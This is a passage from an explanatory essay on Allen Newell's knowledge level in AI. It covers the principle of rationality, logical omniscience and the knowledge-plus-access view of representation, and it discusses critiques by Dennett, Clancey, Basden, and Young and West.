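The law of behaviour is also global, whereas processing at the levels below is local. The principle of rationality connects everything the agent knows and wants directly to what it does, without specifying a mechanism. Newell compared it to Fermat's principle in optics, according to which light travelling between two points takes the path of least time. Light moves more slowly in water than in air, so the quickest route from a lamp beside a pool to a coin on the bottom bends at the surface, making the part in air longer and the part in water shorter than on a straight line. A physicist can find this route by comparing whole paths, or by using the local law of refraction, which gives the bend from the angle at which the light meets the surface and its speeds in air and water. Both methods give the same answer, although the light doesn't compare routes. In the same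 way, a global principle could describe the courier's behaviour correctly even though local processes in her brain produce it.

The comparison with Fermat's principle shows that a global law and a local mechanism are compatible, but it isn't evidence that people or computers follow the principle of rationality. Newell also pointed out that Fermat's principle specifies the quickest path, while the principle of rationality doesn't define a best action and allows any action that leads to the goal.

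The remaining difference is that the knowledge level is radically incomplete. The ordinary levels are determinate, but a full description of an agent's knowledge and goals often doesn't determine what the agent will do. Newell called this incompleteness "radical" because entire ranges of behaviour may have no description at the knowledge level, so that an observer can explain them only at the symbol level.

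Sometimes the principle gives no prediction, as with the courier who has lost her tram. Dietterich, in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, adds contradictory knowledge as a cause. A hungry agent called Garfield knows that refrigerators contain food, but also that unplugged refrigerators don't. When he comes across an unplugged refrigerator, an observer can't use the principle to predict whether he will open it.

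In other cases the principle gives a definite prediction that turns out to be false, because it assumes unlimited memory and time to think. It predicts that someone who has just looked up a telephone number will be able to dial it later, but people often forget. Dietterich describes a perfectly rational chess player who knows the rules, therefore knows where every possible move leads, and never makes a mistake. No physical machine could do the necessary computation. Newell thought the principle works much better for familiar tasks, such as finding the bedroom in one's own house or adding a column of numbers. Even then, it doesn't predict how long they take. Young and West (2018), in *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level*, point out that an observer can predict that people who know the answer to a question will be able to give it. How long they take depends on how their memory stores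 and retrieves the answer.

### Is it a law?

The principle of rationality stopped predicting the courier's behaviour when the tram disappeared, whereas Ohm's law still holds when an engineer removes a resistor from a circuit. A natural objection is that a principle that so often predicts nothing is not a law.

Newell replied that the knowledge level is an attempt to predict behaviour as well as possible from information outside the agent. Nobody can inspect the courier's mental processes, but anyone can look at the same streets and timetables. Her goals are internal, but they are fairly stable, and an observer can infer them from what she has done before or ask her. If nobody can predict better from such information, Newell argued, then the incompleteness "must be tolerated".

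Newell anticipated the complaint that anyone can escape a counterexample by calling a theory an approximation. He answered that AI researchers had spent 25 years developing a second approximation, the symbol level, which can explain many of the knowledge level's failures. People already roughly combine the two levels when they allow that a friend may have forgotten something, may not have thought through the consequences or may be under stress. Newell considered these mixed descriptions untidy but often better than pure knowledge-level ones.

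The program Soar shows how a process at the symbol level can settle a choice that the available knowledge leaves open. As Rosenbloom and colleagues explain, Soar chooses by combining stored preferences, for example that one action is better than another. If these preferences are incomplete or inconsistent, the program reaches an impasse and creates a subgoal to resolve it. It may then try out the competing actions, evaluate the results and use them to form new preferences.

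Basden sees a danger in relying on the symbol level, because Newell gave no way to estimate how much symbol-level detail an observer must add. If the observer must add all of it, Basden argues, the knowledge level is redundant. This may be right for someone who has a program's code and wants to predict its behaviour exactly. It is less convincing for predicting people, since nobody has their code, or a program that nobody has written yet. In *The Knowledge Level – The First Twenty Years*, Basden quotes Bobrow's recollection that Newell regretted that nobody had worked out the idea of the knowledge level in technical detail.

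Basden also argues that the symbol level has gaps too. If a program releases memory and later uses the value it stored there, another program may have changed that value, and nothing in the first program explains the change. But a programmer would call this a bug and could fix it, whereas there is nothing to fix in a courier who has two incompatible goals.

A more serious problem for the law is that an observer can easily protect it from false predictions. If the courier takes the taxi even though the tram would satisfy both goals, the observer can decide that she also wanted to be comfortable. In Dietterich's more extreme example, Garfield empties a refrigerator, and an observer could suppose that he thinks it will explode unless he eats everything in it. Basden notes that people also act out of duty or custom. A courier who gives up her seat on the tram may only be doing what people expect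 of her. The observer could add a goal of being polite, but if every custom becomes a goal, the law can no longer predict behaviour because it fits anything a person might do.

The philosopher Karl Popper had proposed a similar principle for the social sciences, that people act appropriately to their situation as they see it. He considered it strictly false and almost empty of content, but still useful. Young and West regard the two principles as practically identical and suspect that Newell had Popper's in mind, although they found no reference to Popper in Newell's work. Newell's version can be tested if the observer decides what the agent's goals and knowledge are before making a prediction. An observer who has watched the courier keep to both limits on twenty trips can predict what she will do on the next one, and the prediction may be wrong.

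Rosenbloom and colleagues define a system's intelligence as the degree to which it approximates a knowledge-level system, so perfect intelligence would require unlimited internal resources. Newell and colleagues add that an architecture that supported the knowledge level perfectly would have no independent effect on behaviour, and that much of psychology is the study of the effects it does have. Dietterich similarly treats the ideal agent as a standard for measuring real programs. The principle is therefore useful even when its predictions are wrong. But no behaviour could refute a standard, so this usefulness doesn't support Newell's stronger claim that the knowledge level exists in nature.

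## What knowledge is, and how symbols carry it

Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. For example, an observer might explain why a courier took the tram by saying she knew it would get her there on time. Observers ascribe knowledge in this way to predict what an agent will do. The definition describes what knowledge does but leaves open what it is made of, so any system of symbols that produces the right actions can carry it.

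Philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. By that standard, the courier knows that the trams are running only if they are running and she has good reason to think so. Logicians often keep the truth condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* gives it as Kₐφ → φ, meaning that if agent a knows φ, then φ is true. Newell's definition requires neither truth nor justification. If the courier sets off for the tram stop during a strike, an observer can explain the trip by ascribing to her the "knowledge" that the trams are running, even if she has no good reason to think they are.

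Newell accepted that, in philosophers' terms, AI deals only with beliefs. His colleagues assumed that all knowledge contains errors and called their programs knowledge systems anyway. This usage is sensible for predicting behaviour, but the word "knowledge" then no longer separates people who are well informed from people who are mistaken.

Newell took the definition from the way his colleagues talked. They might say that a chess program can't avoid a draw because it doesn't know about repeated positions, meaning that it would make the same mistake however long it ran. They also said that a table of data held some knowledge before anyone had written the code to use it. In both cases, knowledge is a competence that makes actions possible, whether or not they ever happen.

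An observer who starts from behaviour has to use the principle of rationality in reverse, looking for knowledge and goals that would make the behaviour rational. Dietterich points out that knowledge found this way is always consistent. The courier may have two conflicting ideas about when the tram leaves, but she still turns up at one time, and the observer needs to ascribe only the idea that explains when she arrives.

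### The observer and the agent

Newell drew a diagram with an observer on one side and an agent on the other. Suppose the agent is the courier and the observer is a dispatcher at her company. The dispatcher ascribes to her a body of knowledge, K, which includes the timetable and fares, and a set of goals, G, which are to arrive on time and stay within budget. He can see where she is and what she could do. From this he works out that she will take the tram.

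The courier has only a symbol system, S, that lets her choose actions as if she had K and G. The dispatcher is also an agent. His knowledge, K′, includes everything in K, the fact that the courier knows it, and the corresponding facts about her goals. But he too has only a symbol system, S′, which lets him calculate what someone with K and G would do. The diagram therefore contains two symbol systems and no object that is the knowledge. A further dispute is whether K is a fact about the courier or only part of the dispatcher's description of her.

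The dispatcher can predict what the courier will do without a theory of her brain. He imagines having her goals, looks at the same timetable and works out what he would do. Newell thought this was why people find knowledge-level prediction so natural. But the observer's own thinking affects the prediction. If the dispatcher is good at spotting connections between tram lines, he may expect the courier to find a route that would never occur to her. Dietterich notes the same problem when the observer uses a computer program as the model. The planning program STRIPS, for example, can get caught in endless loops, and its failures are unlikely to match those of the agent it is supposed to imitate.

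### Why the knowledge is not a finite structure

Newell argued that no finite structure can hold an agent's knowledge of the world, so S cannot be the knowledge itself. On his view, the knowledge level differs in this way from the lower levels, where each level's medium corresponds to a physical structure at the level below, as a bit does to a range of voltages.

His example was a single chess position. A player who wants to win might ask whether the queen can take a pawn, whether it could next move, whether it could if the bishop moved, and whether it could if the rook were ever captured. The list has no obvious end, and any answer might affect the player's choice, so a structure identical to the player's knowledge would have to contain all the answers.

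Newell considered the objection that both the player and the position are finite. He replied that an observer can't set a limit in advance on what the player will work out. To do that, the observer would need a model of the player's mental processes, and the knowledge level leaves those out.

This reply doesn't prove that the knowledge is infinite, because there may be a limit that the observer can't state. Chess has a finite number of positions, so a finite table could in principle list a good move for each. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) makes a similar point about conversation. If two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one decides that the other is conscious, a finite table could give a suitable reply to every possible conversation up to that point. But the table would be too large to fit in the observable universe, so size alone rules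 out a physical table in such cases. Other knowledge really is infinite, such as the sums of all pairs of whole numbers, which a few rules for addition determine.

Newell's argument therefore counts against the idea that knowledge is a stored list. It doesn't show that a finite system can't have the knowledge, and Newell thought that one could. For him, each element of knowledge states that an action in a given situation leads to a particular goal, and an agent's knowledge is all the elements its processes could produce. Since the agent can't store them all, it has to produce them as needed, and an intelligent agent produces the ones that matter for the task.

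This is Newell's fourth surprise, after the agent's lack of structure, its global law and its radical incompleteness. The medium at every lower level is passive. Someone can point to a list of theorem names on a blackboard or in a computer's memory, but not to knowledge. An observer can see the symbols and has to imagine what the system's processes could get out of them.

### Knowing everything that follows

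According to Newell, if an observer describes what an agent knows with a set of logical statements, the agent knows everything that can be inferred from those statements together. This full set of consequences is the logical closure of the statements. Defined this way, an agent seems to know far too much. Anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic, for example, would know every theorem that follows from them, including those that no mathematician has ever thought of.

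The usual logic of knowledge leads to the same result. It treats an agent as knowing a statement if the statement is true in every "possible world", meaning every way things could be that fits the agent's information. Suppose that in all these worlds today is Tuesday and the shop is closed on Tuesdays. Then the shop is closed today in all of them, so the agent knows that too. By the same reasoning, the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, even one whose proof is a thousand pages long. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) calls this the logical omniscience problem.

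Newell knew that philosophers had repeatedly rejected closure because counterexamples are easy to find. He kept it because he saw the knowledge level as an approximation that the symbol level can correct. This works well for a chess program. If the program knows the rules and the position contains a forced win in eight moves, closure implies that the program knows how to win. A programmer who knows that the program searches only four moves ahead can predict that it will miss the win and explain why.

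The correction works less well for people. Newell admitted that there is no good way to determine exactly which inferences a person will make. The correction is therefore hardest to apply when an observer can't see how the agent works, which is when the knowledge level is most useful. Basden also objects that Newell used radical incompleteness to explain why nobody meets closure in practice, and closure to explain the incompleteness. The argument isn't fully circular, because the princess's dilemma leaves her choice open even without closure. But Newell did treat two separate problems, missing predictions and false predictions, as one.

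Contradictions are harder to dismiss as a matter of approximation. Suppose one page of the courier's diary says that a delivery is due at three, and another says that it isn't. The first page implies that the delivery is due at three or the moon is made of cheese. Together with the second page, this implies that the moon is made of cheese. Any other statement follows in the same way, so under closure she would know everything, true or false. Newell acknowledged the difficulty and added that, in general, no finite effort is sure to find or remove a contradiction. As possible responses, he mentioned developing new logics and using logic only within limits, as part of a larger system.

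Closure also leaves out the computation needed to find an answer. In 2011 the largest known prime number was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, which would fill about 30,000 printed pages. There must be a next prime after it, and a programmer could write a program certain to find it eventually, but nobody would call that number known. Aaronson suggests that the difference lies in the available methods. We can write out the digits of the first number in a number of steps proportional to its length, but nobody knew a comparably efficient method guaranteed to find the next prime. If so, the everyday meaning of "know" depends partly on how much computation an answer takes, which Newell assigned to the symbol level.

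One remedy is to include the agent's procedure in the definition. In what Halpern and Pucella call algorithmic knowledge, an agent knows a statement if its own procedure returns "yes" for it. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, similarly hold that nobody can tell what knowledge a set of written facts provides without specifying what reasoning to expect. These proposals avoid omniscience, but they give up the advantage that Newell wanted, because the dispatcher would have to know how the courier thinks. Allowing only easy inferences doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent that always knows whatever follows from its knowledge in one easy step also knows whatever follows in a million easy steps. Estrup (2025), in *The problem of logical omniscience*, argues that the problem of omniscience is broader and deeper than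 philosophers have usually supposed.

Newell's account contains two kinds of closure. Suppose a program stores "line 4 is a tram line" and "every tram line stops at the station" but has no procedure for combining them. The program knows that line 4 stops at the station under logical closure, but not under the test that Newell's colleagues applied to the chess program, because its present procedures could never produce that conclusion, however long they ran.

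Dietterich adopts the second kind. He asks what a program would do if it had unlimited time and memory but kept its existing procedures. A fast program and a slow one then have the same knowledge if they would eventually choose the same actions. Nobody can run this test, but a programmer can often tell from the code whether more computing would change the result. This is the better definition for programs because it ignores speed without crediting them with reasoning they can't do.

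### Translating the knowledge level into symbols

Every systems level needs a reduction to the level below. The first two columns of this table follow Newell, and the third applies them to an imaginary program that drives a delivery van.

| Knowledge level | Symbol level | In the delivery program |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The whole symbol system | The complete program, running on its computer |
| Actions | Symbol systems with transducers, which convert signals into physical effects or the reverse | Routines that steer the van and read its cameras |
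| Knowledge | Symbol structures and the processes that use them | A street map and the code that looks things up in it |
| Goals | Knowledge of the goals | A record that a parcel must reach Mill Street by three, and the code that uses it |
| Principle of rationality | The whole problem-solving process | The search for a route and the choice of what to do next |

Along with the goal, the van's program may store useful methods for reaching it and records of earlier attempts. Newell thought it hardly mattered whether these counted as part of the goal or as general knowledge.

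The table is tidier than a real program would be. At the knowledge level, one principle applies uniformly to everything the agent knows. At the symbol level, the map might be in one format and the delivery times in another, and part of the route-finding method might be built into the code that reads the map. Newell compared this to a baby's skin, which looks smooth until seen under a microscope. A real program therefore won't necessarily have a separate module for each row. Critics who call the knowledge level dualist question whether the reduction goes far enough.

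The table also doesn't explain why a pattern in memory is about Mill Street and not another street. Newell said that the knowledge level assumes this connection between pattern and street. He left the explanation to the symbol level, where symbols designate things, and to the physical mechanisms that make designation possible.

### Representation as knowledge plus access

Newell summarized the relation between the knowledge and symbol levels as "representation = knowledge + access". Access is the process of getting knowledge out of a data structure in a form that can guide action.

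Suppose a computer stores a million names with their telephone numbers, and someone wants Garcia's number. If the names are in alphabetical order, the program can look at the middle name, discard the half that can't contain Garcia, and repeat. Each comparison halves the list, and 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, so about 20 comparisons are enough. If the names are in no particular order, the program has to check them one by one, which takes half a million comparisons on average to find a name that is there and a million to establish that a name is missing. Both lists contain the same knowledge, but finding a name takes about 25,000 times as many comparisons in the unsorted one.

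Sorting doesn't speed up every operation. A program can add a name to the end of an unsorted list immediately, but in a sorted list stored as one continuous block it has to move half a million entries on average to make room. Sorting by name also doesn't help someone find whose number they have. For Newell, how much computation each part of the knowledge requires depends on the representation.

Augusto rearranges Newell's slogan as representation − access = knowledge, so that knowledge is what remains when we ignore the effort of getting at it. This is a helpful reading, although nobody can literally subtract access from representation.

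The slogan helps explain the mutilated chessboard. A complete description of the board, including its colours, already implies that 31 dominoes can't cover it. The totals, 32 and 30, contain less knowledge because they omit the positions of the squares, but they make the important fact easy to reach. The slogan doesn't explain how to find such a representation. Newell said that his theory defines what a representation is and leaves the study of good and bad ones to the symbol level.

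Newell also used the distinction to sort his colleagues' work. MYCIN, a program for medical consultation, contributed mainly at the knowledge level by capturing what medical experts know, and its reasoning method was already familiar. Hans Berliner's backgammon program contributed a better way to score positions, without the sudden jumps that occur when a program switches scoring rules, but it added nothing to what people knew about backgammon.

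### Small agents inside a program

Engineers often mix the knowledge and symbol levels by describing a program's parts in terms of what they know. Hearsay-II, a system for understanding speech, had separate modules for subjects such as grammar and the sounds of speech. The modules, which its designers called "knowledge sources", worked together through a shared memory called a blackboard. Newell thought such mixed descriptions were useful because they let a designer decide what a module has to know before working out how to build it, and later summarise complicated behaviour without listing every operation.

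A knowledge-level explanation can assume a homunculus, a smaller intelligent agent inside the system, which Newell had warned about in connection with representation. If we say a program understands sentences because one of its modules understands grammar, we still have to explain how the module understands grammar. Newell answered that the problem disappears once someone builds the whole system, because the builder has to replace every knowledge-level description with data structures and processes.

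But then the finished modules may be too simple to count as intelligent, and it is puzzling that describing them as agents works at all. Newell's explanation was that their goals and surroundings are very limited. A spelling checker, for example, has a list of words, receives one word at a time and only has to mark those that aren't on the list. A simple lookup does everything a perfectly rational agent would do with that task. This explanation is convincing for a working program, but not for a box labelled "planner" in a psychologist's diagram of the mind, because nobody has yet specified a mechanism that does the planning.

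### Logic as a tool for analysis

Newell could now separate two uses of logic that the dispute over resolution had confused. A program can store logical statements and reason by proving theorems from them. Logic is then one of many representations, and may be a slow one. A researcher can also use logic to state exactly what knowledge a map, a diagram or a program contains, even if the system never proves a theorem. Newell considered logic essential for this second use because its rules of inference are explicit, whereas nobody could write down all the processes by which people get knowledge from a picture or an English sentence.

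Newell once told McCarthy in public that logic was for analysing knowledge, not for reasoning by intelligent agents. McCarthy flatly disagreed. One of McCarthy's examples shows why the issue is difficult. Mary and Mike have the same telephone number, and Pat knows Mike's number. If Pat dials Mike's number, she also dials Mary's, but she doesn't necessarily know Mary's number, because she may not know that the two are the same. A simple logical notation that allows "Mary's number" to replace "Mike's number" everywhere wrongly implies that she does.

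Newell preferred to model Pat as a system with its own data structures. Her memory contains an entry for Mike and may contain none for Mary, so the model keeps what she knows separate from what is true. He acknowledged that modeling her this way is harder when the observer knows only that Pat has either Mike's number or his address. No single picture of her memory shows that, and Newell said the observer would need a description of the model. A description containing "either this or that" is already close to logic, so the example supports his view of logic as a tool for analysis better than it supports doing without logic.

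*Foundations of a functional approach to knowledge representation* (Levesque, 1984) developed this use of logic further. It describes a store of knowledge by what someone can ask it or tell it, not by how it arranges its data, and uses first-order logic for the questions and the facts. The sorted and unsorted telephone lists would count as the same store, since they give the same answer to every question.

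## Whether the knowledge is in the system or in its observer

Newell wrote that computer systems levels "really exist, as much as anything exists", yet he defined knowledge by what an observer can ascribe to an agent. Physicists do not define an electron's charge as whatever they can ascribe to it. If knowledge depends on ascription, it is hard to see how a level made up of knowledge could exist in nature.

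Part of the conflict disappears because the definition concerns what an observer *can* ascribe, so nobody has to be watching. Sugar in a sealed jar is soluble because it would dissolve in water, even if it never touches any. Similarly, a courier walking unobserved to the tram stop knows the timetable if ascribing that knowledge to her would predict what she does. Newell also assumed that an observer can ascribe knowledge correctly, meaning that the agent behaves as if it had that knowledge, so an observer can also be wrong.

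The harder problem is that several ascriptions can fit the same behaviour. If the courier walks away from the customer's street, her dispatcher may suppose that she wants to find the customer but has the wrong address, or that she has the right address and wants to avoid the customer. The walk is rational either way. Watching her for longer will usually rule out one of these ascriptions, but the definition gives no reason to expect that only one will ever remain.

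Saying that a system has a knowledge level is uninformative unless something could show that a system has none. Basden suggests that the computer in a car engine probably has none. Suppose a simple one reads a sensor in the exhaust, adds fuel when there is too much oxygen and cuts back when there is too little. An observer could still describe it as an agent that wants the right mixture of air and fuel and knows whether the present mixture is right.

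Newell answered that rational, goal-directed systems have a knowledge level, and that a system is rational exactly to the extent that a knowledge-level description fits it. Having a knowledge level is therefore a matter of degree, and he gave no minimum. He also thought such descriptions useful for some animals and all computer programs, presumably including the one in the engine. He argued that levels are real partly because each applies to a narrower class of systems than the level below. That argument is weaker if every program has a knowledge level, because the class then hasn't narrowed.

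Newell's other argument was that each level has a technology. For the knowledge level, this would be a routine way to turn a list of knowledge and goals into a working agent, which he could only imagine. Anyone who programmed in Lisp automatically got a system that could manipulate symbols and carry out any computation. He hoped that programmers might one day get rationality automatically too, but called this "still mostly hope". So in 1980 the knowledge level had not met the test he applied to the levels below it.

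### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) had already described much the same kind of prediction. His 1971 article "Intentional Systems" sets out three ways to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. The physical stance is to work from the physics of its circuits, and the design stance is to work from how its program is meant to function. The intentional stance is to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position, and then to look for the best move. Against a good program, only the intentional stance is practical. Philosophers use "intentional" for any state that is about something, including beliefs and desires as well as intentions.

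Dennett reprinted the article in *Brainstorms* (1978), the book Newell cited, and developed the idea in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Young and West quote the later book's instructions for predicting behavior. The observer decides to treat something as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. The observer then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

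Newell had no doubt that he and Dennett were trying to characterise the same class of systems, and he said that rationality had the same role in both accounts. He matched Dennett's intentional stance to the knowledge level, and the subpersonal stance, which Dennett illustrated with flow diagrams of AI programs, to the symbol level. Newell also approved of Dennett's break with the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, whose work had led to the view that nobody could ascribe beliefs or desires to a system while viewing it as physical. Young and West quote Newell as if he thought the intentional stance were cut off from the physical, but he was describing the assumption that Dennett had dropped.

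Newell complained that Dennett did not discuss knowledge, gave no technical analysis and did not work out the reduction to symbols. His main objection was that Dennett treated a stance as something the observer adopts, which made the levels depend on the observer. In *Is there an Autonomous 'Knowledge Level'?* (1986), Dennett later commented on a chapter by Newell, and Newell commented on Dennett's book in 1988.

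Dennett did not think that observers could ascribe whatever beliefs and desires they liked. In one of his examples, someone could explain why a lectern never moves by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. But everyone can already predict that a lectern will stay where it is, so ascribing the belief and desire does not improve the prediction.

By this standard the engine computer does badly too. An observer can predict everything it does, including its mistakes, from the rule "add fuel when the sensor reports too much oxygen". If the sensor sticks at that reading, the computer will keep adding fuel. The observer could also predict this by saying that the computer falsely believes there is too little fuel, but using the rule takes less effort. Dennett himself was more generous to simple devices. He was willing to ascribe very minimal beliefs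 to a thermostat, and he saw no sharp line between a thermostat and a person.

### When a pattern is real

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern can be real even if only certain observers notice it. For him, data contain a pattern if there is a shorter way to describe them than listing every item. He illustrated this with pictures of black and white bars made of dots, with different amounts of random noise added.

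Suppose such a picture has 900 dots. Listing them all takes 900 bits. If noise has changed only nine dots, we can instead state the rule for the bars and list the nine exceptions. Ten bits can pick out any one of 1,024 positions, so the exceptions take about 90 bits, and the rule adds only a little more. This picture contains bars whether or not anyone sees them. If each dot instead has an even chance of being changed, the bars disappear, and no description is likely to be much shorter than the full list.

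Dennett thought of beliefs and desires as patterns of this kind in behaviour. In *The Intentional Stance* he imagined a contest between an ordinary person and a Martian who can predict everything from physics. They overhear a woman on the telephone asking her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, to pick up a bottle of wine. The person predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by tracking an enormous number of particles, and finds the person's success miraculous. The Martian also misses that the same two people would still have arrived with wine if the husband had driven a different way or gone to a different shop, even though the particles would have moved completely differently.

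Young and West find Dennett unwilling to commit to whether such patterns exist. In "Real Patterns" he called his view a mild realism, which is closer to Newell's position than the phrase "eye of the beholder" suggests. But he accepted that two observers might see different patterns in the same behaviour and predict it equally well overall, while making different mistakes. He thought there might then be no fact about which observer was right.

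Newell said that when AI researchers explain an action by saying that a theorem prover "knows the distributive law", they mean that some structure in the program holds the law and that the program used that structure in choosing the action. This is stricter than his official definition, which mentions only behaviour. A programmer can test the explanation by deleting the structure, which would be much harder to do with a courier. If the program behaves the same without it, the explanation was wrong, even if it predicted the action.

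### Clancey and the expert systems

In the 1980s many companies and laboratories built expert systems, programs that give specialist advice using rules and facts collected from human experts. The knowledge engineers who collected this material complained of a "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". They pictured experts as having ready-made knowledge that had to be extracted slowly through interviews.

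William Clancey, who had spent years analysing such programs, rejected this picture. In *The Knowledge Level Reinterpreted* (1989), he argued that knowledge engineers build models of things in the world, often for the first time, and that the expert is an informant about how those things behave. SOPHIE, a program for teaching electronics, used a descriptive model to control and interpret a numerical simulation of a circuit. SACON, which advised engineers on analysing structures, used simplified equations to estimate stress and bending, then recommended programs that could do the detailed work. Users could judge SOPHIE's simulation by how well it matched the circuit. Similarly, Clancey wanted people to judge a medical program by whether its diagnosis accounts for the patient's symptoms, and not only by the name of the disease.

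Clancey extended this point beyond what expert systems model, arguing that some descriptions don't apply to an isolated system at all. Tennis elbow, for example, can't be explained by examining only the player or only the court, because it results from how the two have interacted over months or years. Another example was SUMEX, a shared computer at Stanford that crashed every autumn. Replacing circuit boards would not have helped, because the crashes happened when the first October rains wet the telephone lines to Santa Cruz. The wet lines overloaded the computer with false copies of the signal that users sent to get its attention.

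Clancey thought that knowledge-level descriptions cover the agent and its surroundings together, from a particular observer's point of view, and that it is a mistake to look for matching structures in the agent's head. He compared this mistake to one described by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a visitor sees all the colleges and then asks where the university is.

Clancey found support for his reinterpretation in Newell's own statements that no physical structure is the knowledge and that knowledge "can only be created dynamically in time". But the reinterpretation is a rival theory, because the two men disagreed on two points. Newell held that the agent's own processes produce knowledge from its data structures when it needs to act, while Clancey held that the observer produces it while making sense of what the agent does. Clancey also denied that knowledge-level descriptions reduce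 to mechanisms inside the agent, whereas Newell required such a reduction for every level.

Clancey's tennis elbow example supports less than he wanted. The history of play explains the injury, but the damage is now in the player's arm, and a doctor can find it there. The same may be true of knowledge. A courier learns the tram routes by travelling around the city. If she then sits in a windowless room with someone who has never been to the city, she can draw the routes and the other person can't. Something about her must account for the difference, even if it looks nothing like a stored timetable.

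Clancey also confused dependence on a system's surroundings with dependence on its observer. If a delivery company copies one program into vans in two towns that each have a Mill Street, the same pattern in memory will concern a different street in each town. What the program knows therefore depends partly on where it is, but it isn't a matter of opinion. Whether a woman is an aunt also depends on facts about other people, and an observer can still get it wrong.

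Clancey (1993) applied the argument to workplaces in *The knowledge level reinterpreted*, a longer chapter with the same main title. He described models of reasoning as brittle because people reinterpret rules and procedures as they go along. He accepted that stored rules cause a computer's behaviour but objected to assuming the same of people. This position is more defensible because it leaves the rules of an expert system inside the machine and treats the claim that people have similar rules in their heads as a separate hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

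Clancey's account doesn't help much in deciding whether to ascribe knowledge to the engine computer. On his view, an observer ascribes knowledge to explain recurring interactions between an agent and its surroundings. The engine computer has these interactions, but so does a river that repeatedly flows round obstacles on its way to the sea. Clancey was writing about human experts and did not say how to exclude such cases.

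### Newell's reflections and the pragmatist reading

Newell returned to the subject in *Reflections on the Knowledge Level*, which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 1993, after his death. In a passage quoted by Basden, he complained that nobody had taken seriously "the proposition that the knowledge level was not invented". Basden counted 328 citations of the address by May 2001 and found that almost everyone who referred to the knowledge level had ignored this claim. Basden reads the complaint as Newell repeating that the level exists in nature. It could also mean something more modest that Newell said in the address, that AI researchers were already using the idea before he named it. Their use of the idea is weaker evidence that the level exists in nature, since a whole field can rely on an idea that is useful but doesn't describe anything real.

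The *Reflections* also shows that Newell did not count every useful description of a system as a level. He and his colleagues had developed the problem-space computational model, which describes a system by the states it can be in, its goal states, and its knowledge of which step to choose next. For a delivery program, the states might be places on a map and the steps might be turns. Basden places this model between the symbol level and the knowledge level, but Newell assigned it to the symbol level because he knew of "no way to have a genuine system level" in between.

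This is a difficulty for Young and West, who argue that Newell is best understood as a pragmatist. Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, held that our idea of a thing is our idea of its practical effects. Young and West conclude that the knowledge level is real because knowledge has such effects, as when people put up buildings from blueprints or save lives with medical discoveries. They compare knowledge to gravity, which nobody can see or touch but which moves physical objects.

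They also connect Newell's levels with Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers, who make watches from 1,000 parts. Each time a watchmaker adds a part, there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption, which makes the unfinished work fall apart. One builds each watch in a single run and succeeds about four times in 100,000 attempts, since 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.00004. The other builds stable units of ten parts and finishes a unit about nine times out of ten. Simon argued that, for the same reason, evolution favours organisms built in stages. The parable is a good argument that brains contain parts within parts, but it doesn't show that they have a knowledge level, since according to Newell, building bigger parts out of smaller ones does not normally create a new systems level.

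Practical effects are not enough to show that a level exists. The constellation Cassiopeia helps sailors find north, although its stars are at very different distances and don't form a physical group. A pragmatist could answer that Cassiopeia is a real pattern for anyone looking from Earth. Young and West take a similar view of knowledge. They borrow from the philosophers William Bechtel and Andrew Hamilton the idea that things such as symbols and rules are real under certain boundary conditions, the circumstances in which they work consistently and predictably. For the knowledge level, these conditions come from the agent's surroundings or the problem it is working on.

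On this view, a system can have a knowledge level in one situation and lack it in another. An ordinary chess program has one during a game, when an opponent can predict its moves from its goals and the position, but not when someone asks it for directions. An observer can test this claim by naming the situation in advance and seeing whether the predictions succeed. The claim is also more limited than Newell's claim that the level exists as much as anything does. A simple engine computer works consistently whenever the car is running, so Young and West still need a reason to exclude it.

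### The missing foundation

Basden accepts that the levels exist but thinks Newell never justified the claim. In Basden's view, the theory lacks a principle that explains what makes something a level. Without one, nobody can decide whether to accept new candidates, such as the computer scientist Nick Jennings's social level for groups of agents or Basden's own "tacit level" of shared cultural assumptions.

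It is also unclear where an agent's knowledge ends. Basden asks whether a computer connected to the Internet knows everything on the Internet. The theory doesn't separate important from trivial knowledge either. Auscor, a program that predicts corrosion, "knows" both that acid can corrode metal and that the OK and Cancel buttons go at the bottom of a dialog box.

Basden quotes a more fundamental objection from the computer scientist Brian Gaines, who pointed out that Newell's notions of knowledge, goals and rationality can be defined only in terms of one another. Knowledge is whatever makes behaviour rational, and rational behaviour is whatever serves the agent's goals according to its knowledge. This circularity doesn't make the theory empty. Newton's mechanics relates force, mass and acceleration in much the same way, yet its predictions can fail, because a mass measured in one experiment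 must also hold in the next. Ascriptions of knowledge can fail too, if the observer must keep them the same across cases.

Basden draws on the Dutch philosopher Herman Dooyeweerd (1894–1977) to propose that levels differ in the kind of meaning they involve. The pattern 01100001 is eight bits at one level, but at the next it can be the letter "a" or the number 97. Basden says that whoever describes the system, whether its designer or its user, assigns this extra meaning. This brings back the original difficulty, because unless something about the system can make an assignment wrong, the observer decides which levels it has. A car mechanic could then give the engine computer a knowledge level just by talking about what it knows.

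### Giving the system a new fact

An observer can test whether a system has a knowledge level, so the answer need not be left to the observer's choice. The observer first settles what the system's goals are, and then changes what the system could know. If a dispatcher tells the courier that the trams are on strike, she may take a bus, borrow a bicycle or telephone the customer. These actions share hardly any movements, and no short rule lists them all, but each makes sense for someone who wants to deliver a parcel on time. A good delivery program should also pass. Someone who tells it that a bridge is closed can predict, without having read the code, that the van will go another way.

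The simple engine computer fails because its only input is the sensor's reading, and it responds to that reading in only one way. If the sensor breaks, a mechanic can't tell the computer the actual mixture and have the computer correct it another way. Describing the computer as an agent therefore lets us predict nothing that the rule about oxygen doesn't.

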